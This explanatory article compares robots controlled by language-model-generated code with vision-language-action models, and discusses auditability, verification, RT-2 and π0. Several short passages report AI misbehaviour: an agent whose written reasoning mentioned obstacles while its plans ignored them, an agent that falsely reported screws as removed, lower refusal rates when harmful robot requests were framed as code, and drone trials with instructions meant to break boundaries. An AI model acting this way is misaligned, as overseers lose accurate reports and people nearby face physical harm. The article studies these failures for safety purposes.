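# Are vision-language-action models replacing robot control by generated code?

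## Two ways for a language model to control a robot

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can control a robot in two ways. In code as policy, the model writes a computer program that moves the robot when it runs. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, without a program for the task. Engineers train it on recordings of robots at work.

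Both designs try to remove the need to program robots by hand. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers have long done this work, breaking a goal into steps and writing out what the robot should do when a step fails. Such programs can be precise and easy to inspect, but they take a lot of skilled labour and are often hard to adapt to another task. VLAs have since become common. The newsletter Construction Physics lists Figure, Unitree, Physical Intelligence and Nvidia among the companies that use them, though it expresses doubt that anyone can yet know whether they will stay the main approach. Their spread matters to people outside robotics because a person can read a program before it runs but has nothing comparable to read with a VLA.

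### The parts of a robot controller

Roboticists call whatever chooses the robot's next action a policy. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write it as π(A | o), read as "the actions A, given the observation o". The observation consists of the camera images, the instruction and the robot's measurements of its own joints. A policy can be a neural network, but it can also be a program written by an engineer or a language model, hence the name "code as policy".

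A generated program that worked out every motor command would be far too long, so it calls primitives, which are ready-made functions for seeing and moving. One primitive might take the word "mug" and return a position; another might close the gripper. Primitives vary widely in size. In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) gave their programs a function that picks up one named object and puts it on another. Fu and colleagues also test much smaller ones, such as one that only calculates the joint angles that bring the gripper to a given point. Larger primitives contain more of the robot's behaviour, leaving less of it in the program's text. A primitive can even contain a trained network. For the pick-and-place function, Liang and colleagues suggest CLIPort, a policy that learns from demonstrations.

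An embodiment is a particular robot body with its own joints, sensors and grippers. To move a code-as-policy system to a new body, engineers replace the functions that the program may call. A VLA learns from recordings of particular bodies, so its makers often pool data from many different robots. Some models also receive a label identifying the robot in each example. Kadam and Parsa count more than a million recordings from 22 embodiments in Open X-Embodiment, a shared dataset used to train many academic VLAs.

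Control rate is the number of new commands a robot receives each second. The publication Understanding AI puts the ideal at about 50, but large networks are much slower. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) introduced Google's RT-2 as the first VLA, and the model's largest version managed only one to three commands per second. Most newer VLAs for handling objects get around this by using action chunks, which are short sequences of future motions that the network predicts in one pass and the robot then executes. Code as policy has less trouble with control rate because, once the program is written, the motion functions and the robot's own controller handle the fast control without the language model. However, the robot has to wait while the model writes the program.

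The recordings that VLAs learn from are mostly teleoperated demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer stores the camera images and the robot's actions. Each demonstration is paired with a short instruction describing the task. Collecting RT-2's demonstrations took 13 robots and 17 months in an office kitchen, and Understanding AI puts their number at more than 130,000. Brohan and colleagues state that RT-2's physical skills do not go beyond those in the robot data, although training on web images and text lets it apply those skills to objects and commands absent from the demonstrations. Code as policy needs no new demonstrations for the language model, but its vision functions and any primitives that contain a neural network still have their own training data.

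### One task, two outputs

Suppose a mug, a plate and an open laptop are on a desk, and a person tells a robot arm, "Put the mug on the plate and keep the gripper away from the laptop."

Under code as policy, the language model would write perhaps ten or fifteen lines of Python. The program would call a vision function to find the three objects, set a minimum distance from the laptop, say 15 centimetres, and plan a gripper path that keeps that distance. It would then call functions to grasp the mug, follow the path and release it over the plate.

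A VLA built like RT-2 would output eight whole numbers. Understanding AI gives the example "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". The numbers encode whether the task is finished, a small shift of the gripper in three directions, a small turn about three axes, and how far the gripper should open. The robot makes that move, the camera takes a new picture, and the network produces eight more numbers. This may repeat dozens of times before the mug reaches the plate. Many newer VLAs output movements in chunks of several steps, using continuous values instead of whole numbers.

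If the model wrote the words about the laptop into the program, a reader can find them there as a name and a distance. None of the VLA's eight numbers corresponds to those words, so if training has made the network avoid laptops, a reader can tell only from the path the gripper takes.

This does not make the program safer, because the line of code about the distance can look correct even when the robot's behaviour is unsafe. The vision function may miss the laptop, or the motion function may keep the gripper 15 centimetres away but swing the robot's elbow into the screen, which the instruction literally allows.

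### What auditability consists of

Auditability is the degree to which someone other than the developer can inspect a robot's behaviour, test it against a rule and explain it. Giving a robot a single grade for auditability is a mistake, because it could provide the information one group of people needs but not what another needs. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) presents a draft standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, with a separate scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups. A safety certifier, for example, needs evidence of how the maker tested the system and, at the higher levels, its source code. An accident investigator needs a record of events and ideally of the machine's internal decisions.

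When a language model controls a robot, it helps to distinguish four things a person might be able to do: read the intended behaviour before it runs, check it against a rule, replay it afterwards, and find the part at fault.

The most obvious advantage of generated code is that people can read it. Someone who knows Python can look at the mug program before the arm moves and see what it is meant to do. Liang and colleagues call such programs interpretable for this reason, but they admit that they cannot tell in advance whether a response will be correct. With an RT-2-style model, a reader could decode only the next eight numbers into a small movement of the gripper, because the rest of the path does not exist until the camera has taken more pictures.

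Software can check a robot's movements against a rule without any information about why it moves as it does. It compares each commanded position with the position of the laptop and rejects any that is closer than 15 centimetres. This works for a VLA too. *Inspect Robots* (2026), a framework for evaluating robots, passes every action through a series of "guards" before the robot executes it. A program can sometimes allow a more thorough check, of the whole path before the arm moves, but only if the path does not depend on camera images taken along the way. Either check can fail if its information about the laptop's position is wrong.

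Replaying means using a record to reproduce what the robot did. Inspect Robots stores every observation the policy receives and every action chunk it outputs, which is most of what is needed to replay a VLA. A copy of the model alone is not enough. *Same Weights, Different Robot* (2026) points out that scaling factors and controller settings affect how a network's outputs drive the motors, so two robots with the same network and identical outputs can still move differently. For generated code, the text of the mug program is likewise of little use for a replay without the exact versions of the functions it called and the positions the vision function returned during the run.

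Even a perfect replay may not explain a failure. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* gives the example of driverless cars with simple event recorders, whose data showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why.

Generated code helps an investigator find out why a robot failed. If the gripper knocks the laptop off the desk, the vision function may have misjudged the laptop's position, the motion function may have strayed from the path, or the language model may have left the distance out of the program. With the program and a log of its function calls, the investigator can test each possibility separately. *VLM-DEWM* (2026), a paper on robots in manufacturing, similarly argues that when a part jams during assembly, operators need to know whether a blocked view, a drift in the geometry or a false assumption in the plan caused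 it. An end-to-end model, which engineers train as a single network from sensor input to motion, has no explicit variable for any of these causes that an operator could look up.

Researchers on self-driving cars had this argument earlier. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) and *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) both list as an advantage of systems made of separate modules that engineers can trace errors to their source. The 2020 survey also lists a drawback, which is that engineers have to decide beforehand what each module passes on to the next. The planning software can therefore take account of a ball only if someone has put "ball" on the list of things to detect. Similarly, a robot program that looks for a mug, a plate and a laptop will miss the glass of water next to them.

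Some experimental evidence suggests that passing one test of auditability is weak evidence of passing another. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) independently trained eight networks on each of two simple simulated control tasks, one of them balancing a pole on a cart, and turned their logged behaviour into if-then rules. The rule sets overlapped a good deal, at 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical, yet in new situations the networks chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, about what chance would give. Liu also treats an exact replay as proof that the record is true, but not as evidence about causes. These are toy problems and the work of a single author, so the percentages don't apply to a robot arm in a kitchen, but the warning against taking success on one test as success on another still seems sound.

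### What "replacing" could mean

Whether VLAs are replacing generated code depends first on how "VLA" is defined. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) counts code as one of eight kinds of output that a VLA can produce. By that definition, code as policy is a kind of VLA, and the question no longer makes sense. Brohan and colleagues introduced the term in a narrower sense, which covers only models that output the robot's actions directly and so excludes code as policy.

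Even then, "replacing" runs together three questions:

- What produces the motion in new systems? It can be a learned network, or conventional motion software that a program calls.
- What makes the task-level decisions, such as grasping the mug before going to the plate, or judging that the job is done?
- Does a model still write code while the robot is in use?

A robot's decisions and its motion can come from different sources. In Hi Robot, which Kadam and Parsa cover, one model breaks an instruction into short English commands and a separately trained VLA carries them out. Neither model writes code. A generated program could also make the decisions and call a VLA as one of its primitives. Someone who counts only what moves the arm would credit VLAs in both cases and miss that the second system still has a program people can read.

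*On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple, distinguishes three roles for a general-purpose model. The model can pick from a fixed set of skills, such as grasping and placing, and change the plan as it goes. It can write the whole program beforehand, in which case it cannot rethink the approach once the arm is moving. Or it can stay involved throughout the task and command the arm directly, running code when that is useful. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) describes another arrangement, in which a coding agent (a language model that writes, runs and corrects code with little help) trains a policy for the robot. The agent may write a great deal of code during development, but a trained network produces the motion when the robot is in use.

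### From 2022 to 2026

Liang and colleagues, then at Google, published *Code as Policies* in 2022. In March 2023 Google announced PaLM-E, a large model that issued commands in English for a smaller model on the robot to carry out. RT-2 followed that July. Its developers dropped the smaller model, trained the large one to output the actions itself, and coined the name vision-language-action model (VLA). OpenVLA, with freely available weights, and π0, from the start-up Physical Intelligence, came out in 2024, and VLAs spread through the industry.

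Generated code regained attention in 2026, this time written by coding agents. In March, Fu and colleagues released CaP-X, a framework for testing such agents on robot tasks. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), which appeared in September, agents revise their robot programs after seeing camera images and the results of earlier attempts. The Apple paper followed in November. Its general-purpose model chooses the robot's motions as the task unfolds and uses code as one of its tools.

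## How a generated program controls a robot and what a reviewer can check

Code as Policies (Liang et al., 2022) is a good example of how generated code controls a robot, because it published both its prompts and the programs the model wrote in response. Later systems give the model camera images and let it rewrite its program, but the basic steps are much the same.

### From a typed command to a moving arm

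Liang and colleagues used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on source code, without training it further. Their prompt starts with "hints", which are mostly import statements that name the functions available on the robot, such as `get_pos`, which returns an object's position, and `put_first_on_second`, the pick-and-place function. A few examples follow, each consisting of a command written as a Python comment and the code that carries it out. The user's command goes at the end as another comment, and Codex continues the text with code for that command.

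The resulting program can include loops as well as sequences of actions. When told to move a red block to the right in 5 cm steps while it was to the left of a blue bowl, Codex wrote a loop that checks both positions, moves the block and checks again. The prompt contained no such loop. Once the loop is running, the robot can respond to what its camera detects without calling the language model again. Codex also turns vague words into numbers. In one example, "a bit to the right" became a shift of 0.1 in the robot's coordinates.

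Sometimes the program calls a function that does not exist, which Liang and colleagues allow on purpose. Their software searches the program's syntax tree (the code broken into its grammatical parts) for undefined functions and prompts Codex again to write each one. It then checks the new functions the same way until none are undefined. In one case Codex had called a made-up function, `get_obj_bbox_area`, and when prompted again it wrote three lines of code that calculate the area of the box around an object from the box's corners.

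Before running a program, the software rejects it if it contains import statements, variable names beginning with two underscores, or calls to `exec` and `eval`, two Python functions that run text as code. Python then runs the program, and the arm moves whenever the program calls a motion function. These rules make it harder for a bad program to tamper with the computer, but they don't restrict where the arm moves.

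### What the 2022 tests measured

Liang and colleagues demonstrated Code as Policies on an arm that drew shapes, an arm that rearranged plastic toys on a table, and a mobile robot in a kitchen, but gave no success rates for these demonstrations. Their figures for whole tasks come from a simulated arm with ten blocks and ten bowls, with 50 trials per task. On multi-step tasks with unfamiliar objects and instructions, Code as Policies succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 64% for a language model that planned in English and 0% for CLIPort, a network trained on 30,000 demonstrations. On spatial tasks of the kind CLIPort had trained on, it succeeded 97.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% for Code as Policies.

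"Code as Policies" also tested generated code without a robot. RoboCodeGen, its own set of 37 problems, asks for functions such as one that finds the closest point in a set. With the recursive method, 95% of Codex's answers passed the human-written tests, against 81% without it. On HumanEval, a standard set of general programming problems, the paper's headline success rate was 39.8% for a single randomly sampled answer, and the rate was 53.0% when Codex always chose the most likely next word. Both results beat earlier published work but are now mainly of historical interest. None of these tests measured whether a person reading the code would notice a dangerous program.

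### A program for the mug task

The program below is an illustration and does not come from any real system. It carries out the command to put the mug on the plate and keep the gripper away from the laptop.

```python
KEEP_OUT = 0.15  # metres between gripper and laptop

mug = find_object("mug")
plate = find_object("plate")
laptop = find_object("laptop")

to_mug = plan_path(gripper_position(), mug.position,
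                   avoid=laptop.box, margin=KEEP_OUT)
to_plate = plan_path(mug.position, plate.position,
                     avoid=laptop.box, margin=KEEP_OUT)

follow(to_mug)
close_gripper()
follow(to_plate)
open_gripper()
```

The three `find_object` calls use the camera, and `plan_path` returns a list of gripper positions that should stay outside the keep-out zone. Only the last four lines move the robot.

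Someone who reads the program before it runs can change the 15 cm if that seems too close, and can also see what the program leaves out. The program never tests whether the gripper is holding the mug, so if the mug slips, the arm will still move to the plate and open an empty gripper. It is also unclear which point on the mug `mug.position` refers to. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot programs written by language models, describes a made-up but realistic scene in which a gripper closes on air because the program aimed at the centre of a coffee pot instead of its handle.

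Reading the code is also safer than relying on the model's account of its reasoning. In the SafeHarness study, which Li and colleagues cover, researchers told coding agents to avoid obstacles, but the agents still knocked obstacles out of place in most episodes. One agent discussed the obstacles in its written reasoning and then produced plans that ignored them. In the mug program, a reviewer could spot the same mistake because `avoid=laptop.box` would be missing.

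Software can check the program against a rule in two ways before the arm moves. It can confirm from the program's text alone that each call to `follow` uses a path from `plan_path` and that each path has a margin of at least 15 cm around the laptop. This check needs no camera and applies wherever the laptop is, as long as `plan_path` works properly. The software can also run the program as far as the first `follow`, measure the distance from the laptop to every point on both paths, and stop the program if any point is too close.

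The second check works here because the program plans both paths before the robot moves. Someone other than the model should write the check. Li and colleagues warn that when one model writes both a program and its test, the program can pass even though both are based on a misreading of the task.

ASPIRE, a coding-agent system in the same survey, records every perception, planning and control call, including its arguments, returned value and camera images. With a log like that, an investigator could rerun the mug program without the robot, using the recorded object positions in place of the camera, and recover the planned paths. The rerun would not reproduce the mug slipping out of the gripper, because the slip was a physical event that the program does not describe.

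**Finding the part at fault.** In one ASPIRE run, a navigation target lay within about 20 cm of a table edge, which triggered collision avoidance and made the planner fail. The log showed which call failed, and the agent fixed the problem with a routine that tries several angles of approach. In another study, Fly-by-Code, agents worked on six simulated tasks for flying robots that handle objects. They succeeded 31.7% of the time with only the program's terminal output, and 48.3% with execution traces.

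It is less clear whether the diagnosis has to be accurate to help. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, a small code-writing model tried to recover from 252 failures. It recovered in 85.3% of cases when given advice matched to the failure, and in 86.1% when given advice meant for a different failure. The readers in all these studies were language models, so the results are only indirect evidence about what a human investigator could learn from a log.

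### Neural networks underneath the program

The most basic objection to calling generated code auditable is that much of what determines the robot's behaviour is not in the code. `find_object` would almost certainly be a neural network. Liang and colleagues used two, ViLD and MDETR, to find objects from verbal descriptions. Nobody can read such a network to learn why it located the laptop where it did. Even *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey that praises code as a medium people can inspect, excludes raw perception and the physical state of the world from what it counts as code.

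The program still gets the network's answer through a named call. `find_object("laptop")` returns a position, which an investigator can draw on the camera image and compare with the real laptop. This is a limited advantage over a VLA, because the investigator can learn that the vision function was wrong but not why.

It also does not prevent the accident. If the vision function gets the laptop's position wrong, the mug program can pass both checks and the gripper can still hit the screen. Li and colleagues note that this applies to formal verification in general, since a program that satisfies a correct specification can still act unsafely if the observed state is wrong or an action has a different effect from the one in the model.

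The log can be wrong in the same way. In a study of a machine that takes apart electric-car batteries, 11 of the 13 failures on the harder task in one mode of operation were false reports of success. The agent's inventory listed screws as removed when they were still in place. *CodeActionBench* also contains failed tasks in which the robot completed the motions the program commanded. A log entry showing that `follow(to_plate)` finished is evidence that the arm completed its motion, but someone still has to check where the mug is.

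### Verifying code and looking before acting

A robot can reduce this risk by checking what it does not know before it acts. *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes NeSyRo, a system that does this as part of verifying its code. It starts with an instruction, a list of known facts such as "the drawer is locked", and a hand-written description of each of the robot's skills, including when it can be used and what it changes.

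The language model first writes a specification of the task, then a program. An SMT solver, software that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, checks the program against the specification. If the check fails, the solver identifies the part that caused the failure and the model tries again.

NeSyRo then goes through the program one skill at a time and gives each a confidence score:

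confidence = C × L

C is a second, smaller language model's estimate of how plausible the step is, given the situation and similar past examples. L is 1 if a conventional planning program can find a plan that includes the step given the known facts, and 0 otherwise. The two are multiplied, so a step that the planner rules out scores zero however high C is.

When the score falls below a threshold, NeSyRo writes a short extra program, called a safe probe, to gather the missing information. The probe might look inside a drawer or test whether the drawer is locked. It goes through the same checks before it runs. The model then rewrites the uncertain step using the new information and continues until every step passes.

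Ahn and colleagues tested this on a real Franka arm with some of the relevant facts withheld. NeSyRo completed 57.5% of tasks and took 7 irreversible actions, while plain Code as Policies completed 10.6% and took 53. The difference in irreversible actions may matter more for safety than the difference in completion rates. A third system, which used a language model to review the code without running it, also completed 10.6% and took 29 irreversible actions. NeSyRo did worst on tasks that needed a light switched on, at 20%, and having all the facts did not raise that figure because the arm could not press the switch accurately enough.

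In simulated tests, checking a program's logic seemed to help mainly when the robot's information was complete. Ahn and colleagues tested a version of Code as Policies with an SMT check but no probes, which helps separate the effect of the logic check from that of probing. With all the facts available, the check raised success on long tasks from 40% to 55%. When more than half of the essential facts were missing, this version failed every long task, as did plain Code as Policies, while NeSyRo completed 45%.

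NeSyRo gives a reviewer the program, a specification and a record of which step failed which check. But the same model writes both the specification and the program, so if it misunderstands the instruction, the solver may confirm that the program meets a wrong specification. The plausibility score C also comes from a neural network, so a reviewer cannot trace it to a reason. Ahn and colleagues list the all-or-nothing logic score and the dependence on predefined knowledge as limitations.

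*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes SafeGate, a system that tries to base its checks on sources outside the task instruction. Its framework comes from two international safety standards, ISO 13482 and ISO 12100. SafeGate analyses the hazards of a command and can reject it before the model writes any code. If it allows the command, it draws up a "task safety contract" of conditions that must hold, checks the plan against them with an SMT solver, and keeps monitoring while the robot moves. An outside reviewer could at least compare such a contract with a published standard.

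### Code that nobody reads

Code as Policies sends each program from the model to the robot within a single session, without requiring a person to read it. Newer systems make programs even harder to review. In VLCP (Li et al.), the model rewrites its control function at intervals during the task. Across 57 simulated tasks, it succeeded 35.1% of the time, compared with 3.5% when the model wrote the function only once. With a gain that large, few developers will want to make the robot wait for a person to approve every revision.

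The model is a poor substitute for a human reviewer. The survey also includes a simulated test of seven leading models, which refused 73% of harmful robot instructions when the request was in ordinary text, but only 25% when it was to write a Code as Policies program.

Software can check generated control code quickly. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) describes an audit of generated code for an industrial process against 11 formal requirements, such as never overshooting a target. An SMT solver tries to prove that the code meets each requirement for every valid input, which testing on examples cannot do. The audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per program, fast enough to screen thousands of candidates.

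The same project shows how an audit can go wrong. Mismatched settings made 22 acceptable programs appear to break the rules. A more worrying bug made the tool keep using an old value when it could not translate a piece of code. As a result, it "proved" one requirement for 63 programs, including the best one, using a number that never changed. The researchers fixed these bugs before producing their final results and concluded that verification tools need their own tests.

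The requirement itself can also be written incorrectly. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o was tested on translating task descriptions into a formal planning language, using a benchmark called Planetarium. Of its translations, 94.4% were solvable but only 24.8% meant the same as the original description. A solver would have found plans for most of the wrong translations, so running it would not have revealed the errors. Newer models probably do better than GPT-4o.

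Developers can also finish the program before the robot goes to work. In *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller* (2026), one language model writes the controller and another improves it until it passes a set of software tests. The robot then runs the finished controller without a language model, so a reviewer can read the same version that runs. In ACE-CaP-0, a project covered by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 developed programs on two real robot arms, and the finished programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials across eight tasks without a person or model intervening.

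This works best for a robot that repeats known tasks. A household robot that takes new instructions from its owner will still need new code, or at least new combinations of old code. Finished programs can also become too long or complicated to read easily. In tests of RHO, another system in the survey, programs spread over several files succeeded 70% of the time and single-file programs 64%. Finite-state machines, a rigid format that is usually easier to analyse, succeeded 18% of the time, but a different model wrote them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

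### Motion hidden inside the primitives

A reviewer who reads `put_first_on_second("mug", "plate")` learns that the mug should go on the plate but nothing about the arm's path. Smaller primitives would show more of the path, but models did better with large ones in CaP-X's tests. If the primitive is a VLA, the reviewer sees little more than the instruction the program passes to it.

A reviewer can get around this by examining the robot's trajectory instead of the program's text. *RoboCritics* (2026) presents a system that runs a generated program, records the robot's configuration at each moment, and passes the record to "critics", which are checks based on expert knowledge for collisions, excessive joint speeds, unsafe poses, and places where two parts of the robot could pinch a hand. The language model uses the results to revise the program, and the user can inspect and approve the changes.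 In the mug task, a collision check could catch the elbow swinging into the laptop, which the rule about the gripper would miss.

Engineers can also put limits inside the primitive. If `follow` rejects any path that enters the keep-out zone, the limit applies even if the model omits `avoid=laptop.box`. DroneServer, a drone system in the survey by Li and colleagues, uses the same principle. Its developers ran 110 simulated trials with instructions designed to make a drone leave its permitted area. The language model declined 48 of the commands, the server blocked the other 62, and no drone crossed the boundary.

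That strongly supports enforcing limits outside the model, but it only weakly supports generated code, because DroneServer's model sends individual commands instead of writing programs, and the same barrier could stand between a VLA and a motor. The boundary was also easy to enforce because it stayed in the same place. A laptop can move, so a keep-out zone inside `follow` would still depend on `find_object` to locate the laptop.

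## How a vision-language-action model turns images into motion

A VLA has no `follow` function where an engineer could add a keep-out zone, and no `find_object` function that returns the laptop's position. VLAs differ mainly in how they produce the numbers that move the robot. RT-2 picks them from a fixed list of symbols, much as a chatbot picks words. π0 and its successors start with random numbers and adjust them in small steps until they form a motion.

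Engineers build both on a vision-language model, a network that has learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures. The network divides each camera image into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers, the same format it uses for pieces of text. It can then process a patch showing the corner of the laptop and the word "laptop" together in one sequence. Engineers train the network further on robot recordings so that it outputs motions instead of answers in words.

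### Action tokens in RT-2

Chatbots write text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary, and at each position the network gives every token a probability. Brohan and colleagues used the same method to generate motion. They divided the range of each motion value into 256 equal bins and reserved 256 tokens, called action tokens, to represent the bins.

Suppose the gripper can move at most 5 cm to either side in one command, so that the range runs from −5 to +5 cm. (This range is made up for the example.) Each bin is then 10/256 cm wide, or about 0.39 mm. Counting from 0, the bin for a movement x is

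bin = (x − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) × 256, rounded down

A move of +2 cm gives 7/10 × 256 = 179.2, so it falls in bin 179. To carry out the command, software converts the bin back into a distance. If it uses the middle of the bin, the gripper moves 2.01 cm, about a tenth of a millimetre too far. The rounding error never exceeds 0.2 mm, which hardly matters when handling a mug. The bins also limit the size of a single move, because no token represents a move of 6 cm.

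Brohan and colleagues built RT-2 on two vision-language models, PaLI-X and PaLM-E. PaLI-X already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000, so the token "179" represented bin 179. PaLM-E had no such tokens, so the team reassigned its 256 least-used tokens to represent the bins.

Each training example was a question and an answer made from one moment of a demonstration. The question included the camera image and asked what action the robot should take to do the task. The answer was the eight tokens for the action the robot took. Training raises the probability of the correct token at each position, as it does for text. Roboticists call this behaviour cloning, because the network learns to imitate whoever was steering the robot.

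Training reduces a measure of error called the loss, and the usual loss for tokens ignores how far apart two bins are. If the demonstration has bin 179, then bins 178 and 3 count as equally wrong, although bin 178 is off by less than half a millimetre and bin 3 by almost 7 cm. The network has to learn the order of the bins from the data.

Robot recordings made up about half of the training mix for the PaLI-X version and about two thirds for the PaLM-E version. The rest was web data, which Brohan and colleagues kept so that the network would not lose the concepts it had learned earlier.

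While the robot is running, the software lets the network choose only action tokens, so it cannot answer a command with a sentence. This restriction guarantees eight usable numbers but does not limit where the gripper moves.

Anyone who has the bin ranges can decode the output. One variant of RT-2 wrote a short plan before each action. Given "Bring me a drink", it produced a plan to pick up a can of 7up and the numbers 1 143 129 123 145 114 115 127. With the made-up range above, the three numbers after the task-finished signal would move the gripper 6 mm along one axis, less than 1 mm along another, and 2 mm in the negative direction along the third. A reader could not tell from the numbers alone that the robot was going for a can.

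### RT-2's trials

Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 trials, largely to test whether web training helps a robot with things its demonstrations never covered. They compared RT-2 with RT-1, a much smaller network trained on the same robot data but not built from a vision-language model. On more than 200 familiar tasks, web training made no clear difference. RT-1 succeeded 92% of the time, and the two versions of RT-2 succeeded 91% and 93% of the time. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-1 fell to 32%, while both versions of RT-2 averaged 62%.

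RT-2 also did better than RT-1 on commands that required knowledge from the web, such as moving a can to a picture of Taylor Swift or a banana to the sum of two plus one. The PaLI-X version succeeded 60% of the time and the PaLM-E version 40%, compared with 17% for RT-1. Both had trouble with arithmetic, where the PaLI-X version succeeded 25% of the time and the PaLM-E version 35%. PaLM-E's earlier training included images of robots in similar scenes, but not the robots' motions, so that version may have had a slight advantage in some of these tests.

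Most of the improvement seems to have come from starting with a trained vision-language model. A version with 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) succeeded in only 9% of unfamiliar situations when Brohan and colleagues trained it from scratch. Starting from the trained model raised this to 42%, and continuing to train on web data as well raised it to 44%. Web data helped the largest model more, raising its success rate from 52% to 63% at 55 billion parameters.

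Many of RT-2's failures were physical. It did poorly at grasping objects by a particular part, such as a handle, and at folding towels. In one test, the arm went to the correct object, a pen, but pushed it so that it rolled off the table.

RT-2 was also slow. Its largest version ran on a cluster of Google's specialised chips, which the robot reached over a network, and even the 5-billion-parameter version produced about five commands per second. These results date from 2023, and newer models have surpassed them.

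### Continuous motion in π0

Writing tokens one by one works poorly for fast robots. A two-armed robot may need 14 numbers for each command, so at 50 commands per second, one second of motion would take 700 tokens. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a network that outputs 50 commands at once as decimal numbers.

The model builds on PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and adds a smaller network of 300 million parameters called the action expert. PaliGemma processes two or three camera images and the instruction. The action expert processes the robot's joint angles and the motion, and it can use PaliGemma's internal results at every layer. It outputs an action chunk, A, containing the next 50 commands. Each command has room for 18 numbers, enough for two arms, two grippers, a moving base and a torso. For simpler robots, the unused places contain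 zeros.

The action expert learns by flow matching, a relative of the diffusion method behind many image generators. Flow matching lets it handle tasks that can be done well in more than one way. Suppose half of the demonstrations take the mug round the left of the laptop and half take it round the right. A network trained to output the single motion closest to all of them will tend towards the average, which goes straight through the laptop. RT-2's tokens can avoid this because the network can give two separate bins a high probability and then select one. Flow matching allows a similar choice between continuous motions.

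In each training step, the software takes a chunk A from a recording and a set of random numbers ε of the same size. It also picks a number τ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

A(τ) = τA + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstrated motion. As τ increases, the mixture changes at the constant rate A − ε. The network receives the mixture, τ and the observation o (images, instruction and joint angles). It learns to predict that rate, and its prediction is written v. The loss is the average squared error over many recordings, random numbers and values of τ:

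loss = average of ‖v(A(τ), o) − (A − ε)‖²

Black and colleagues write the target with the opposite sign, as ε − A, but this must be an error, because it would not work with their rule for generating motions. They choose low values of τ more often so that the network trains more on very noisy mixtures.

When the robot is in use, there is no demonstrated motion to mix in. The software starts with fresh noise, A(0), and takes ten steps:

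A(τ + 0.1) = A(τ) + 0.1 × v(A(τ), o)

Suppose a single value starts as noise at −1 and the correct motion is 2. The correct rate is 2 − (−1) = 3, so each of the ten steps adds 0.3. The value is −0.1 after three steps and 2 after ten. A real network cannot identify the correct motion in advance. It predicts an average rate over all the demonstrated motions that fit the current mixture, so the rate can change from step to step. Different starting noise can therefore lead to a different motion, such as going round the left of the laptop instead of the right.

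### What 50 commands per second means

On a high-end gaming graphics card, π0 takes 73 milliseconds to produce a chunk of actions. The image encoders take 14 milliseconds, the large network's pass over the observation takes 32, and the ten flow-matching steps take 27. The steps are quick because the software stores the large network's results and reruns only the action expert at each step.

π0 can control a robot at up to 50 commands per second, but it does not use a new camera image for each one. On the robots that run at this rate, the software executes 25 of the 50 commands and then runs the network again, which means new images every half second. Two slower types of arm run at 20 commands per second and execute 16 of them, or 0.8 seconds of motion, between images. Black and colleagues tried blending overlapping chunks, but this made performance worse.

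RT-2's largest version used a new image for each command, one to three times a second. π0 takes in new images no more often than that, but its motions are much smoother, which matters for folding cloth. If someone reaches across the desk just after a chunk begins, however, the network cannot respond until the next image. Any faster reaction has to come from other parts of the robot, such as a force limit in the arm's controller.

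### Training and testing π0

Black and colleagues trained π0 in two stages. The first used about 10,000 hours of the company's own recordings, covering 68 tasks on seven robot configurations, plus public datasets that made up 9.1% of the mix. The second used carefully chosen recordings of a particular task, ranging from 5 hours to more than 100. The varied recordings in the first stage include recoveries from mistakes, which the polished demonstrations in the second stage rarely contain.

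Most of the results are progress scores, averaged over ten trials per task. After the first stage alone, π0 came close to a perfect score on folding a T-shirt and on the easier of two table-clearing tasks. After the second stage, it scored more than half the points on each of seven harder tasks, including packing eggs and building a cardboard box. A score of 0.5 for clearing a table can mean that the robot put half the objects in the right bin on every attempt and never finished, so these scores are weak evidence of how often the robot could do the job unattended.

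Black and colleagues also compared π0 with OpenVLA, a larger model with 7 billion parameters that produces action tokens one by one rather than in chunks. When they trained OpenVLA on all of π0's data, it did far worse than π0, even than a version of π0 trained for about as long. OpenVLA did better when they trained it on data from only one type of arm, but still well below π0. They attribute OpenVLA's poor performance on the full data to its lack of action chunks. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in other ways, and the comparison comes from π0's developers.

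Another test is more relevant to the laptop instruction. Black and colleagues gave a series of detailed commands, such as which object to pick up next, to π0 and to a smaller version that did not start from a vision-language model. π0 followed the commands much more accurately, and only π0 performed better overall with them. The smaller version had about one seventh as many parameters, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from web training and how much from size.

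### From π0.5 to π0.7

Physical Intelligence kept flow matching in its later models and mainly changed their inputs. The input to π0.5, released in 2025, includes the next subtask in words, such as "open the fridge door", as well as the overall task. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, April 2026) took this approach much further.

π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters, of which 860 million are in the action expert. It can use up to four cameras, with up to six frames from each, spaced a second apart, so it has a short visual memory. It still outputs chunks of 50 commands, but in five flow-matching steps instead of ten. Action tokens survive in its training. The large network learns by predicting a compressed form of them, called FAST tokens, while the action expert learns by flow matching. Only the action expert's continuous values move the robot.

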